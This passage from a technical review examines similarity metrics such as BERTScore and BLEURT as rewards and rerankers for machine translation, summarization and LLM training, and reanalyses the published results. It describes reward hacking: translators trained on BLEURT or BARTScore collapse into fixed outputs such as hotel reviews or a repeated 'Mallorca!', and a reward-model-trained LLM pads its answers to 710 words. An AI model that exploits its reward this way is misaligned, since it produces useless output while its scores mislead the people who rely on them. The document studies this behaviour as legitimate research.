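| Names | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other nouns | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Verbs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Determiners | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The way the sentence vector is built probably explains this result. When a network learns to recognize paraphrases by averaging word vectors, the words that best identify a sentence, including names and numbers, get longer vectors and so have more influence on the average. The result may not apply to BERTScore, which gives names and numbers no extra weight unless researchers turn on the weighting for rare words.

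In one German example, the reference is "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke". The BLEU-trained system left out the town and wrote "Workers are beginning to clean up workers", while the similarity-trained system included the town. The BLEU-trained system's output had the higher BLEU, 29.15 compared with 25.97, but the lower similarity, 69.12 compared with 95.39. Here the similarity reward clearly penalized a missing name.

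This result comes from a comparison with BLEU training, so it does not show whether names and numbers improved over likelihood training. The $F$ scores measure only whether the right words appear, and a correct name can appear in a false statement. For the reference "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", the similarity-trained system wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar." That was the only version to include the name, and the translator gave it a 0. The similarity-trained Turkish system scored higher on numbers and names than the BLEU-trained one but received lower human ratings.

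Verbs barely improved in any language. An average of word vectors contains little information about who did what, and Deutsch and Roth's analysis of summaries suggests that this is the kind metrics most often fail to reward.

### A reward that omitted the end of the sentence

Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019), in *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, tried a scorer that processes both sentences together. They trained BERT to predict human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. People had rated "A man is playing a guitar" and "A girl is playing a guitar" only 2.8, so the training data included examples in which one wrong noun greatly lowered the rating.

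They used the scorer to train a German-to-English translator with policy gradient, and trained another version on GLEU, an overlap score similar to BLEU but better suited to single sentences. On four test sets, the similarity reward raised predicted similarity by 0.18 to 0.24 points over likelihood training, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for GLEU. BLEU rose by 1.0 to 2.5 points with the similarity reward and 1.2 to 3.7 points with GLEU.

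The GLEU reward gave higher BLEU on all four test sets, whereas the similarity reward gave higher BLEU in Wieting and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different scorers, networks and training methods, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. But the results do show that similarity rewards don't always beat word-overlap rewards.

Some of the similarity-trained system's outputs did not end properly, even where the likelihood-trained system had written a complete sentence. BERT has no end-of-sentence token, so Yasui and colleagues removed that token before scoring, and the reward could not distinguish finished outputs from unfinished ones. The CLIP captions had a similar problem, since their reward did not measure grammar.

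The system rarely paraphrased either. In one published example, "So how do we solve?" became "So how do we solve problems?", which adds a word missing from the reference. Yasui and colleagues suggest that likelihood training had never encouraged paraphrases, so there were few for the reward to reinforce. They had no human ratings and described the results as inconclusive.

### Training along the slope of BERTScore

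When Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore, they suggested using it directly as a training loss. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues did this in BERTTune with soft predictions. Such an average of several word vectors may not resemble any real word, so they also tried two ways of concentrating the weight on fewer words. The more successful one was the *Gumbel-Softmax*. It adds a random number $g_i$, drawn from a particular distribution, to the log-probability of each word and then computes the weight

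$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the value in BERTTune, the weight usually falls almost entirely on one word. If "upheld" has a probability of 0.6 and "rejected" 0.4, their weights without the random numbers would be 0.98 and 0.02. The random numbers give "rejected" the larger weight 40% of the time, so training also explores less probable words. The formula remains smooth, so training can still use the gradient of BERTScore.

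Jauregi Unanue and colleagues first trained ordinary translation models on 141,000 to 172,000 sentence pairs until the models stopped improving. They then continued training with BERTScore as the only objective. The table gives test scores, averaged over three runs, before and after this second stage with the Gumbel-Softmax.

| Direction | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.61 → 33.97 | 77.56 → 78.32 |
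| Chinese to English | 18.28 → 18.39 | 68.04 → 68.45 |
| English to Turkish | 17.68 → 18.26 | 76.55 → 76.75 |
| English to Spanish | 37.80 → 37.96 | 79.31 → 79.33 |

The largest gain in BERTScore was 0.76 points, and the gain in Spanish was negligible. A second embedding-based score, calculated with different networks, also rose in all four translation directions, so the improvement was not specific to the network that supplied the reward.

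The gains did not last if training continued. On the German validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second pass and had returned to its starting level by the fourth. Validation BLEU fell while BERTScore was rising. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues regard the later decline as overfitting and recommend stopping after a few passes. They state that all the BERTScore-trained versions beat the baseline in BLEU on the German test data, but in their results only the Gumbel-Softmax version did. The other two scored 33.58 and 33.39, slightly below the baseline's 33.61.

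There was no human evaluation, only a few chosen examples. In one, the original model wrote "bonobos are also a ted prize winner", while all the BERTScore-trained versions correctly named the singer Bono. In another, the original model mistranslated "national statistics" as "the world record". The corrected translation had a BERTScore of 72.36, compared with 72.10 for the wrong one.

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues use that second example to argue that a small gain in BERTScore can mean a large improvement. It can, but the example also shows how little BERTScore penalizes a serious error. A gain of 0.76 points could come from correcting several such errors or from many harmless changes in wording, and only human ratings could show which.

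### Six metrics, two of which broke the translator

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a translation model can exploit BERTScore. They trained ordinary translation models on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs, then used minimum risk training to optimise them for each of six metrics in turn. The models translated German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English.

Besides BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, the metrics included BARTScore, which measures how probable a text is according to the summarization network BART or a multilingual version of it. The other two, COMET and UniTE, are networks trained to predict translation quality from human ratings. The version of UniTE used here compares the output only with the reference. The table shows how much each score changed in English-to-German translation, at the point where the score used as the reward was highest. A fall of more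 than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Reward | Training steps | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | −100.0% | −176.8% | −79.8% | −574.4% | −397.1% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | −100.0% | −107.5% | +15.0% | −435.0% | −423.1% |
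| COMET | 550 | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% | +10.9% |
| UniTE | 400 | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% | +19.1% |

BERTScore was the only reward that raised every score in the table. Training with BLEURT produced the hotel reviews described earlier, and the two most frequent made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations, or 36%. With BARTScore as the reward, the German-to-English system's most frequent output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

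BERTScore training had similar but less favorable results in the other directions. COMET rose in five of the six directions, by up to 6%, and fell very slightly in English-to-Finnish. BLEU fell by 0.7% and 1.8% in the two Finnish directions. BARTScore training destroyed the translations in five directions. BLEURT training did the same in English-to-German and English-to-Chinese and halved BLEU in English-to-Finnish, but it caused only moderate BLEU losses when the output was English.

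### Why BERTScore did not collapse

Yan and colleagues suggest that metrics without word-level information let a translation model ignore details and drift from the source. With BERTScore, each piece of a hotel review would need a close match in the reference, and a reference such as "123" offers none. A long list of varied words might raise recall by matching many references, but it would lower precision because most of its words would have no match in any one reference. When training on BLEURT produced the hotel reviews, the average BERTScore fell below zero, so BERTScore did detect the collapse.

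A further experiment supports this explanation. When Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with BERTScore in one reward, the repeated sentences disappeared, and COMET and UniTE scores improved substantially. Adding a likelihood loss, which also works word by word, had a similar effect.

But combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and both score the sentence as a whole, so word-level matching is not the only protection. A text that exploits a flaw in one metric may score badly on another that doesn't share it.

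BERTScore may also look safer than it is because training on it made so little difference. The score rose by only 0.1% to 0.9% and peaked within 50 to 300 steps, less than 5% of one pass through the data. BLEU training stopped improving just as early. Collapse under BLEURT took thousands of steps, and the reward kept rising throughout. Yan and colleagues report that scores stayed roughly stable for the rest of the BERTScore training, but the model gained almost nothing from the reward, so it had little chance to exploit it.

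The choice of candidates also limits what this result shows. For each source sentence, training compared twelve outputs from *beam search*, a procedure that looks for the translator's most probable outputs. These tend to be similar, and minimum risk training can reward only the outputs it compares, so it could miss a strange text with a high BERTScore. The same training method did find universal texts for BLEURT and BARTScore, so such texts are at least harder to find for BERTScore. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that generating candidates another way might change the results.

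They also had no human ratings, so they judged each metric by the others. This would miss any flaw that all the metrics share. One likely shared flaw is insensitivity to wrong names and numbers. BERTScore penalizes these errors only lightly, and Yan and colleagues cite a study in which COMET was also insensitive to them.

Human raters assessed BLEURT as a reward in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021). BLEURT training lowered BLEU from 30.21 to 28.94 in German-to-English and from 28.81 to 20.75 in Japanese-to-English. Crowd workers compared 50 translations for each pair of models, with three workers per comparison, and found that the BLEURT-trained systems left out less of the meaning, though adequacy improved only in some languages. A large fall in BLEU therefore does not prove that a system translates worse. All the translations were into English,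 and Yan and colleagues also found no collapse in English output.

Developers now often combine several learned metrics. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a translator trained on quality metrics and a language model's judgment of how natural the text is. Of these rewards, only ChrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, compares the output with a reference.

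### Embeddings that cover many languages

A multilingual sentence-embedding model can compare a translation directly with its source, without a reference. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used one such model, LaBSE, to train Meta's NLLB-200 translator with GRPO. Half of the reward was the cosine similarity between LaBSE embeddings of the source and the output. The other half came from COMET-Kiwi, a reference-free version of COMET.

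A version of ChrF rose in all 13 target languages. For four of them, annotators compared 50 pairs of translations from before and after training, without knowing which was which. In Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained system in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. In Turkish, Bengali and Polish, their preferences did not differ significantly from chance.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that people notice only large gains, since ChrF rose by 3.9 points in Traditional Chinese and by less than 2 in the other three. But Traditional Chinese was a special case because the original NLLB-200 often confuses it with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts. Annotators may have been responding largely to more consistent script, which would not require any improvement in meaning. The experiment also never used LaBSE alone, so the contribution of its cosine similarity is unknown.

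GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can damage a model. A Tibetan translation model improved at first, but over a run of 10,000 steps its ChrF fell from above 20 at the start to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the sampled translations ended up with nearly identical rewards, so the division turned tiny differences into large updates. They had added 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, but that constant has little effect unless the standard deviation is about that small. Keeping the best version of the model from earlier in the run avoided the loss.

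Multilingual embeddings can also give credit for text in the wrong language, because they place a sentence and its translation close together. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, using as its main reward the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference. Without an added check on the output's script, the model often mixed the two languages. When it was trained on BLEU and cosine similarity without that check, average similarity fell from 0.56 before reward training to 0.23.

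With the check, the cosine reward raised similarity to 0.72 and BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using BLEU as the reward instead gave a similarity of only 0.64. Likelihood training on the same data did better than either, with a similarity of 0.83 and a BLEU of 0.60. GPT-5.2, as the judge, preferred the likelihood-trained model's translations in 59.2% of cases and the cosine-trained model's in 33.5%. Likelihood training had three passes and a much higher learning rate, which may explain much of its lead. It also damaged the model's Chinese reading comprehension more than reward training did, which the translation scores do not measure.

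## Does choosing among finished candidates by similarity give better text?

Choosing among finished candidates by similarity usually raises automatic scores, but few people have compared the chosen texts with the ones they replaced. A system can make this choice without policy gradient in three ways. It can use a second network to predict which candidate would score highest, train the generator to give higher-scoring candidates a higher probability, or pick the candidate most similar to the others.

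### A reranker that predicts the score

A summarizer in use has no reference summary, so it can't compute the BERTScore of its candidates. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) instead trains a network that takes the article and one candidate together and estimates, for each metric, the probability that this candidate is the best in its list. The system outputs the candidate whose probabilities have the highest sum.

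A summarizer writes differently on articles it was trained on, so its candidates for those articles would be misleading examples for training the reranker. Ravaut and colleagues therefore split the training data in two, trained a summarizer on each half, and used each summarizer to generate candidates for the other half.

Choosing better among the candidates could have raised scores considerably. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the most probable summary from PEGASUS had an average ROUGE-1 of 44.23 and a BERTScore of 87.39. Someone who knew the reference and always picked the best of 15 varied candidates could have raised ROUGE-1 to 54.30 or BERTScore to 88.97. With 60 candidates, the limits were 57.70 and 89.58.

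The table shows what the rerankers achieved with 30 candidates. BARTScore is negative here, and values closer to zero are better.

| Summary chosen by | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 44.23 | 41.21 | 87.39 | −2.78 |
| Reranker for ROUGE | 47.16 | 43.87 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
| Reranker for BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 41.93 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
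| Reranker for all of these | 46.59 | 43.45 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

The reranker for ROUGE raised BERTScore more than the reranker for both BERTScore and BARTScore. The same happened with BART as the summarizer. One possible reason is that the second reranker adds up its predictions for the two metrics, and the BARTScore predictions may have determined many of its choices. Across PEGASUS summaries, BERTScore correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 (0.86) than with BARTScore (0.68).

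All of these gains are far below the maximum possible. With 15 varied candidates, the reranker for ROUGE achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in ROUGE-1 and a fifth of the possible gain in BERTScore. Using 60 candidates instead of 30 did not help.

Reranking worked less well on XSum, the BBC collection. With 15 candidates from ordinary beam search, ROUGE-1 rose from 47.33 to 48.12, but in several other settings the reranker lowered the average ROUGE score by up to 1.7%. On Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 rose from 26.28 to 29.83.

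Three graduate students compared the reranker's choice with the most probable summary for 50 texts from each collection and picked the more faithful one or called a tie. On average, they picked the reranker's choice more often. This is encouraging because the reranker compares each candidate with the article and could learn to recognize unsupported claims. But Ravaut and colleagues trained the reranker for XSum and Reddit on ROUGE alone, so the votes on those two collections are not evidence about BERTScore.

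### A generator that ranks its own candidates

A separate reranker can help because, after likelihood training, a generator's own probabilities are a poor guide to which candidate is best. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the candidates with the highest and lowest ROUGE in BART's list for each article, and found that BART gave the higher-ROUGE candidate a higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

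BRIO corrects this with a *ranking loss*. A program sorts the candidates $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from best to worst by their score against the reference. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\ f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big),$$

where $f(y)$ is the log-probability of a candidate, adjusted for its length. A pair contributes nothing once the better candidate leads by a margin that grows with the distance between them in the list. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, the best candidate has $f = -0.50$ and the third-best has $f = -0.45$. Their contribution is $-0.45 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.07$, and training will raise the best and lower the third until the order is right. Liu and colleagues added a likelihood loss so that the model could still write.

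The score only determines the order of the candidates, so, as with GRPO, a difference of 0.001 in BERTScore can count as much as a difference of 0.1. A wrong number gets a proper penalty if it is the only difference between two candidates, but so does a harmless change of wording.

Liu and colleagues trained one version with candidates sorted by ROUGE and another with candidates sorted by BERTScore. These are the results on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The BERTScore values are much lower than those from *SummaReranker*, apparently because of baseline rescaling.

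| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (BART) | 44.29 | 21.17 | 41.09 | 27.38 |
| Sorted by ROUGE | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 | 32.11 |
| Sorted by BERTScore | 47.53 | 23.22 | 44.37 | 32.59 |

The choice of score made little difference. Sorting candidates by BERTScore instead of ROUGE raised BERTScore by half a point and lowered ROUGE-1 by a quarter of a point, and both versions scored far above BART on both metrics. The choice made a larger difference in 2019, when Li and colleagues used the two scores as rewards in self-critical training.

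Liu and colleagues take the improvement on both scores as evidence that the model was not exploiting the weaknesses of one metric. That is reasonable for weaknesses the metrics do not share, but both can give a high score to a summary with a wrong name or number, so this comparison would not reveal an increase in such errors.

At least one improvement is visible without a metric. Some references in this collection contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web page. BART reproduced it in 96 of its test summaries, while the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely matched their references well, so training made the model less likely to generate them.

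Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, also found little difference between word overlap and similarity. Their similarity score works like BERTScore but takes its embeddings from the summarizer, which has processed the article. It also matches sequences of one to eight tokens. They generated 15 candidates for each text in four collections of news, Reddit posts and chat conversations. With minimum risk training, the average ROUGE score rose by 3.20% when they used this similarity score and by 3.26% when they used ROUGE. It rose by only 1.64% when they used fixed word vectors, which ignore context.

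The form of the loss mattered more than the score. In a separate comparison using the same similarity score, a ranking loss on pairs of candidates raised ROUGE by 4.27%, while minimum risk training raised it by 3.47%. Similarity training also reduced the share of Reddit summaries that repeated a word or phrase back to back, from 0.90% to 0.12%.

Readers have liked BRIO's summaries less than its ROUGE scores would suggest. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), human annotators clearly preferred summaries by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to BRIO's for both CNN and BBC articles. For the BBC articles, they also preferred those by T0, another general-purpose model. These models differ from BRIO in much more than the loss, so the result does not show that the ranking loss failed. It may reflect the reference summaries, since the same paper calls XSum, the BBC dataset,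 largely unsuitable for training models like BRIO.

Later versions of the method moved away from ranking candidates by their similarity to a reference. *SCURank* (2026) describes a switch from ROUGE to rankings by a GPT model, criticizes those rankings as unstable, and proposes ranking summaries by how rich and important their facts are.

### The candidate most similar to the others

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* needs no references and no further training. It works as follows.

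1. Sample $N$ outputs from the generator for the same source.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs.
3. For each output, average its similarities to the other $N-1$.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

In symbols, the choice from a list $C$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{y' \in C,\ y' \neq y} s(y, y').$$

The average estimates the expected similarity $S(y)$, using the generator's own outputs in place of the texts people would write. If $s$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the procedure becomes majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. A similarity score extends the vote to texts that are never identical.

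Suppose an article reports that a court upheld a ban, and a summarizer produces the four candidates below. The similarities are illustrative.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The court upheld the ban on Monday | – | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.910 |
| B: The court rejected the ban on Monday | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | 0.92 | **0.940** |
| C: The court rejected the ban | 0.90 | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 0.913 |
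| D: Judges struck down the ban on Monday | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – | 0.897 |

The method returns B, which is false, because three of the four candidates make the same mistake. If the court had rejected the ban, the method would have returned a true sentence and discarded the one error, with the same similarity scores. The method therefore helps when the generator is usually right and its mistakes vary, but it reinforces a mistake that the generator usually makes. It can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the article when choosing among candidates.

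A false candidate can be chosen even when all the others are true. Suppose three true candidates are worded differently: "The court upheld the ban", "Judges let the ban stand on Monday" and "The ban survived a challenge on Monday". A fourth, "The court rejected the ban on Monday", is false but shares some wording with each of them. If its similarities to them are 0.93, 0.90 and 0.90, and the true sentences are only 0.88 similar to one another, the false one has the highest average, 0.910. A vote on what the court did would have gone against it three to one. Chen and Eger's tests with false near-copies suggest that this could happen in practice.

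In *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2022), Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky applied the method with BERTScore to tasks including summarization, image captioning, describing data and changing writing style. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli describe this use as successful in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), but point out that such tasks allow a fairly narrow range of outputs. A request to a chatbot can have good answers of quite different kinds, and the answer closest to all of them on average may be a poor example of any kind.

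In one of their examples, a customer's router keeps failing, and the prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Most candidates followed this instruction, but the method, here using BLEURT as the score, chose one that mixed some repair steps with a line for an email.

Eikema and colleagues measured how often this happens by having OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model, write 25 answers of each kind to 3,000 prompts. For one set of prompts, the kinds were a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. For the other sets, the kinds differed in emotion or purpose. They checked whether the method would have chosen the same answer if it had considered only answers of that kind. It would have in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. Comparing answers mainly with others of the same kind raised the figure for BERTScore by almost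 39 percentage points.

### Large language models

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested several scores for choosing among 30 sampled answers to each prompt, using five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the chosen answers, comparing them with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval and grading them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. The table gives the average change from each model's greedy answer. The AlpacaEval figures are in percentage points and corrected for length.

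| Choice among 30 answers | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| Sentence embeddings (SFR) | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Language-model judge | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 | −0.04 |

BERTScore helped slightly, but no more than counting shared words. The judge in the fourth row was Prometheus, a seven-billion-parameter model that graded each answer using another candidate as the reference. Its gain was more than twice BERTScore's.

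Choosing answers by SFR embedding similarity gave worse results on AlpacaEval. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that such embeddings separate texts on different subjects but miss finer differences between answers to the same question. The chosen answers also tended to be longer, which the length correction penalizes. But the result depends on the embedding model. On two of the Llama models, Nomic embeddings raised scores by 1.60 points, while SFR embeddings lowered them by 1.45.

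Much of BERTScore's small gain may come from avoiding unusual wording, which does not require generating 30 answers. On those same two models, choosing by BERTScore gained an average of 1.70 points, while a single sample gained 1.50 when each word had to come from the smallest set of words that covers half the probability. This setting was the best of the eight tested, so its gain may be partly luck, but the other seven also beat the greedy answer.

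The human ratings cover only the judge. Four volunteers compared its choices with greedy answers from the largest Llama 2 model on 60 prompts. They preferred the judge's choice on 18 prompts and the greedy answer on 10, and saw no difference on the other 32. If either answer were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven across 28 prompts would occur by chance almost a fifth of the time. BERTScore gained less than half as much as the judge in the automatic evaluation, so a test of this size would probably not have detected its effect.

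Eikema and colleagues also tested their corrections on ordinary prompts, using BERTScore to choose among 30 answers from OLMo 2. Ignoring similarities below a threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o on the first turn of MT-Bench from 76.3% to 90.0%, but slightly lowered it over several turns and on AlpacaEval. The judge was again Prometheus, and it is hard to believe that an OLMo 2 model of this size really beats GPT-4o three times out of four. They acknowledge that such judges can favor longer answers. They compared only versions of minimum Bayes risk decoding, so these results do not show whether choosing by BERTScore was better than generating a single answer the ordinary way.

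### Choosing compared with training

A reranker can only return a text that the generator wrote. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about minimum Bayes risk decoding, which can do no better than the best answer in the sample. Training can exceed this limit because it changes what the generator writes.

BRIO is the closest comparison because Liu and colleagues used the same ranking loss, with candidates sorted by ROUGE, to train both a reranker and a generator. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on three news datasets.

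| Collection | Original summarizer | Reranker | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 44.29 | 47.28 | 47.78 |
| XSum | 47.46 | 48.13 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | 55.78 | 55.98 | 57.75 |

The reranker achieved 86% of the trained generator's gain on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 42% on XSum and 10% on the New York Times. On CNN and Daily Mail, at least, the main obstacle was selecting the best candidates without the reference. Those candidates had an average ROUGE-1 of 53.99, well above what either system reached.

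*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) compares reinforcement learning with reranking, using metrics that predict human ratings. Both improved translations from English into German and French, and reinforcement learning often did better. Reinforcement learning also raised scores on every type of metric, whereas minimum Bayes risk decoding raised scores only on those based on neural networks.

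A score can help when used to choose among finished answers but not when used for training. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models with DPO on the best and worst of 12 answers to each prompt, as ranked by minimum Bayes risk. After three rounds with the Prometheus judge, the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 5.2% to 8.9%. Training with ROUGE-1 brought no substantial gain, and performance fell in the third round, even though ROUGE-1 had helped when used only to choose answers. They did not train on BERTScore.

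Choosing among finished candidates also limits the damage a bad score can do. If Liu and colleagues' reranker had picked the worst candidate every time, ROUGE-1 on CNN and Daily Mail articles would have fallen to 33.48. Parnell and colleagues' summarizer fell to 3.50 on the same collection when they gave policy gradient too much weight.

For independent samples, the limit is easy to calculate. If the generator writes a certain text with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $N$ samples is

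$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

Choosing among $N$ candidates can therefore make any text at most $N$ times as common. With 30 candidates, a text that the generator writes once in a million attempts can be chosen at most 30 times in a million, however high its score. Training has no such limit, which is how Yan and colleagues' translator learned to write hotel reviews regardless of the source text.

By the same formula, choosing among candidates can make common mistakes much more frequent. If a wrong date appears in 10% of a generator's outputs, at least one of 30 candidates will contain it 96% of the time, so a score that favored the wrong date could select it almost every time. None of these studies directly compares choosing with training by using the same similarity score for each and having people check the facts in the resulting texts.

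## Do these rewards work for training large language models?

Training on BERTScore has improved one language model considerably and made another much worse, a difference due more to the reference texts than to the score itself. A similarity reward trains a model to write more like its references, so it helps when they are better than what the model already writes. In 2026, research on open-ended tasks such as answering questions and writing stories uses another language model's judgment as the reward more often than similarity to a reference.

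### Four rewards for long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they introduced PrefBERT. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 29,536 training prompts came from three datasets with long reference answers: ELI5, which has questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations; Alpaca, which has instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model; and LongForm, which pairs human-written documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them.

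Li and colleagues used ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a reward model with three billion parameters as rewards. PrefBERT is much smaller than the reward model and predicts how people would rate an answer against the reference. The reward model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a reference. Li and colleagues also trained the language models to maximize the likelihood of the reference answers.

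GPT-4 then rated the answers to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5, with the reference answer for comparison. Four of the paper's authors used the same scale to rate the 3B models' answers to a sample of the prompts, without seeing which model had written each answer.

| Training of the 3B model | GPT-4 | Authors | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
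| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Likelihood | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training with BERTScore slightly lowered the 3B model's GPT-4 ratings and lowered the 1.5B model's much more, from an average of 3.21 to 2.47. Training with PrefBERT raised both models' ratings.

GPT-4 also gave high ratings to the model trained with the reward model, but the human raters disliked its answers, which averaged 710 words. GPT-4's preference for long answers doesn't explain the poor result for the 3B model trained with BERTScore, because that model's answers were almost as long as the starting model's.

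### What the human ratings can show

The average human scores for the starting model, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and PrefBERT are close together, and they contain an error. PrefBERT's averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, so its overall average cannot be the reported 3.36. Li and colleagues state that they drew 50 prompts from each dataset, so the overall figure should be the simple average of the three. That average is 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the starting model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.18 for BERTScore. With these corrections, PrefBERT's lead grows and both older metrics fall below the starting model.

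The number of ratings is also uncertain. The published shares of answers rated 4 or higher include 37.80%, 41.46% and 13.41%. None of these is a whole number out of 150, but they are exactly 31, 34 and 11 out of 82. If the averages cover 82 answers per model and individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of a difference between two models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{82}} \approx 0.16.$$

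On that assumption, the differences between BERTScore, ROUGE-L and the starting model could easily be due to chance, whether the published or the recalculated averages are right. PrefBERT's lead over the starting model, 0.15 as published and 0.28 as recalculated, is not conclusive either.

Li and colleagues also used pairwise comparisons to estimate each model's strength, scaled so that the strengths of all seven models add up to 100. Based on human judgments, the strengths were 17.4 for PrefBERT, 17.1 for ROUGE-L, 16.4 for BERTScore and 12.6 for the starting model. The chance that one model beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two, so BERTScore would beat the starting model 57% of the time, and PrefBERT would beat BERTScore only 51% of the time. These estimates suggest that all three rewards helped and that the choice between them hardly mattered.

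Li and colleagues describe the answers from the ROUGE-L and BERTScore models as generic. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, both models only defined each one. This fits the earlier example in which a similarity reward favors a safe generic phrase. But Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that had none of this training, also answered with three definitions, so the reward may not be responsible.

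Training on PrefBERT did not always make answers more accurate. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the PrefBERT-trained model described a technology entrepreneur who founded a furniture marketplace, but the reference describes an Indian film actor. Li and colleagues present this answer as an improvement over the starting model's, even though the starting model described an actor. Layout may have raised the ratings of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers, since 81% of them used headings, lists or similar formatting, compared with 29% before training and 24% after training on BERTScore.

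### Was the training signal too weak?

Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because the average reward changed by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore during training.

This explanation doesn't fit GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so small differences between answers can produce updates as large as big differences do. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards provides no signal, but BERTScore will rarely give four different answers exactly the same score. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise says a GRPO reward should vary within a group whenever the answers differ in quality. The average reward can still stay flat over a whole training run, either because the updates for different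 prompts cancel out or because the model can't get any closer to the references.

A rise of 0.25 is also sizable for BERTScore. BRIO, the summarizer trained to rank its own candidate summaries, raised the score by only about 0.05.

A weak signal should also leave a model much as it was, but GPT-4's ratings of the 1.5B model changed a great deal.

| Training of the 1.5B model | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
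|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| BERTScore | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Likelihood | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| PrefBERT | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

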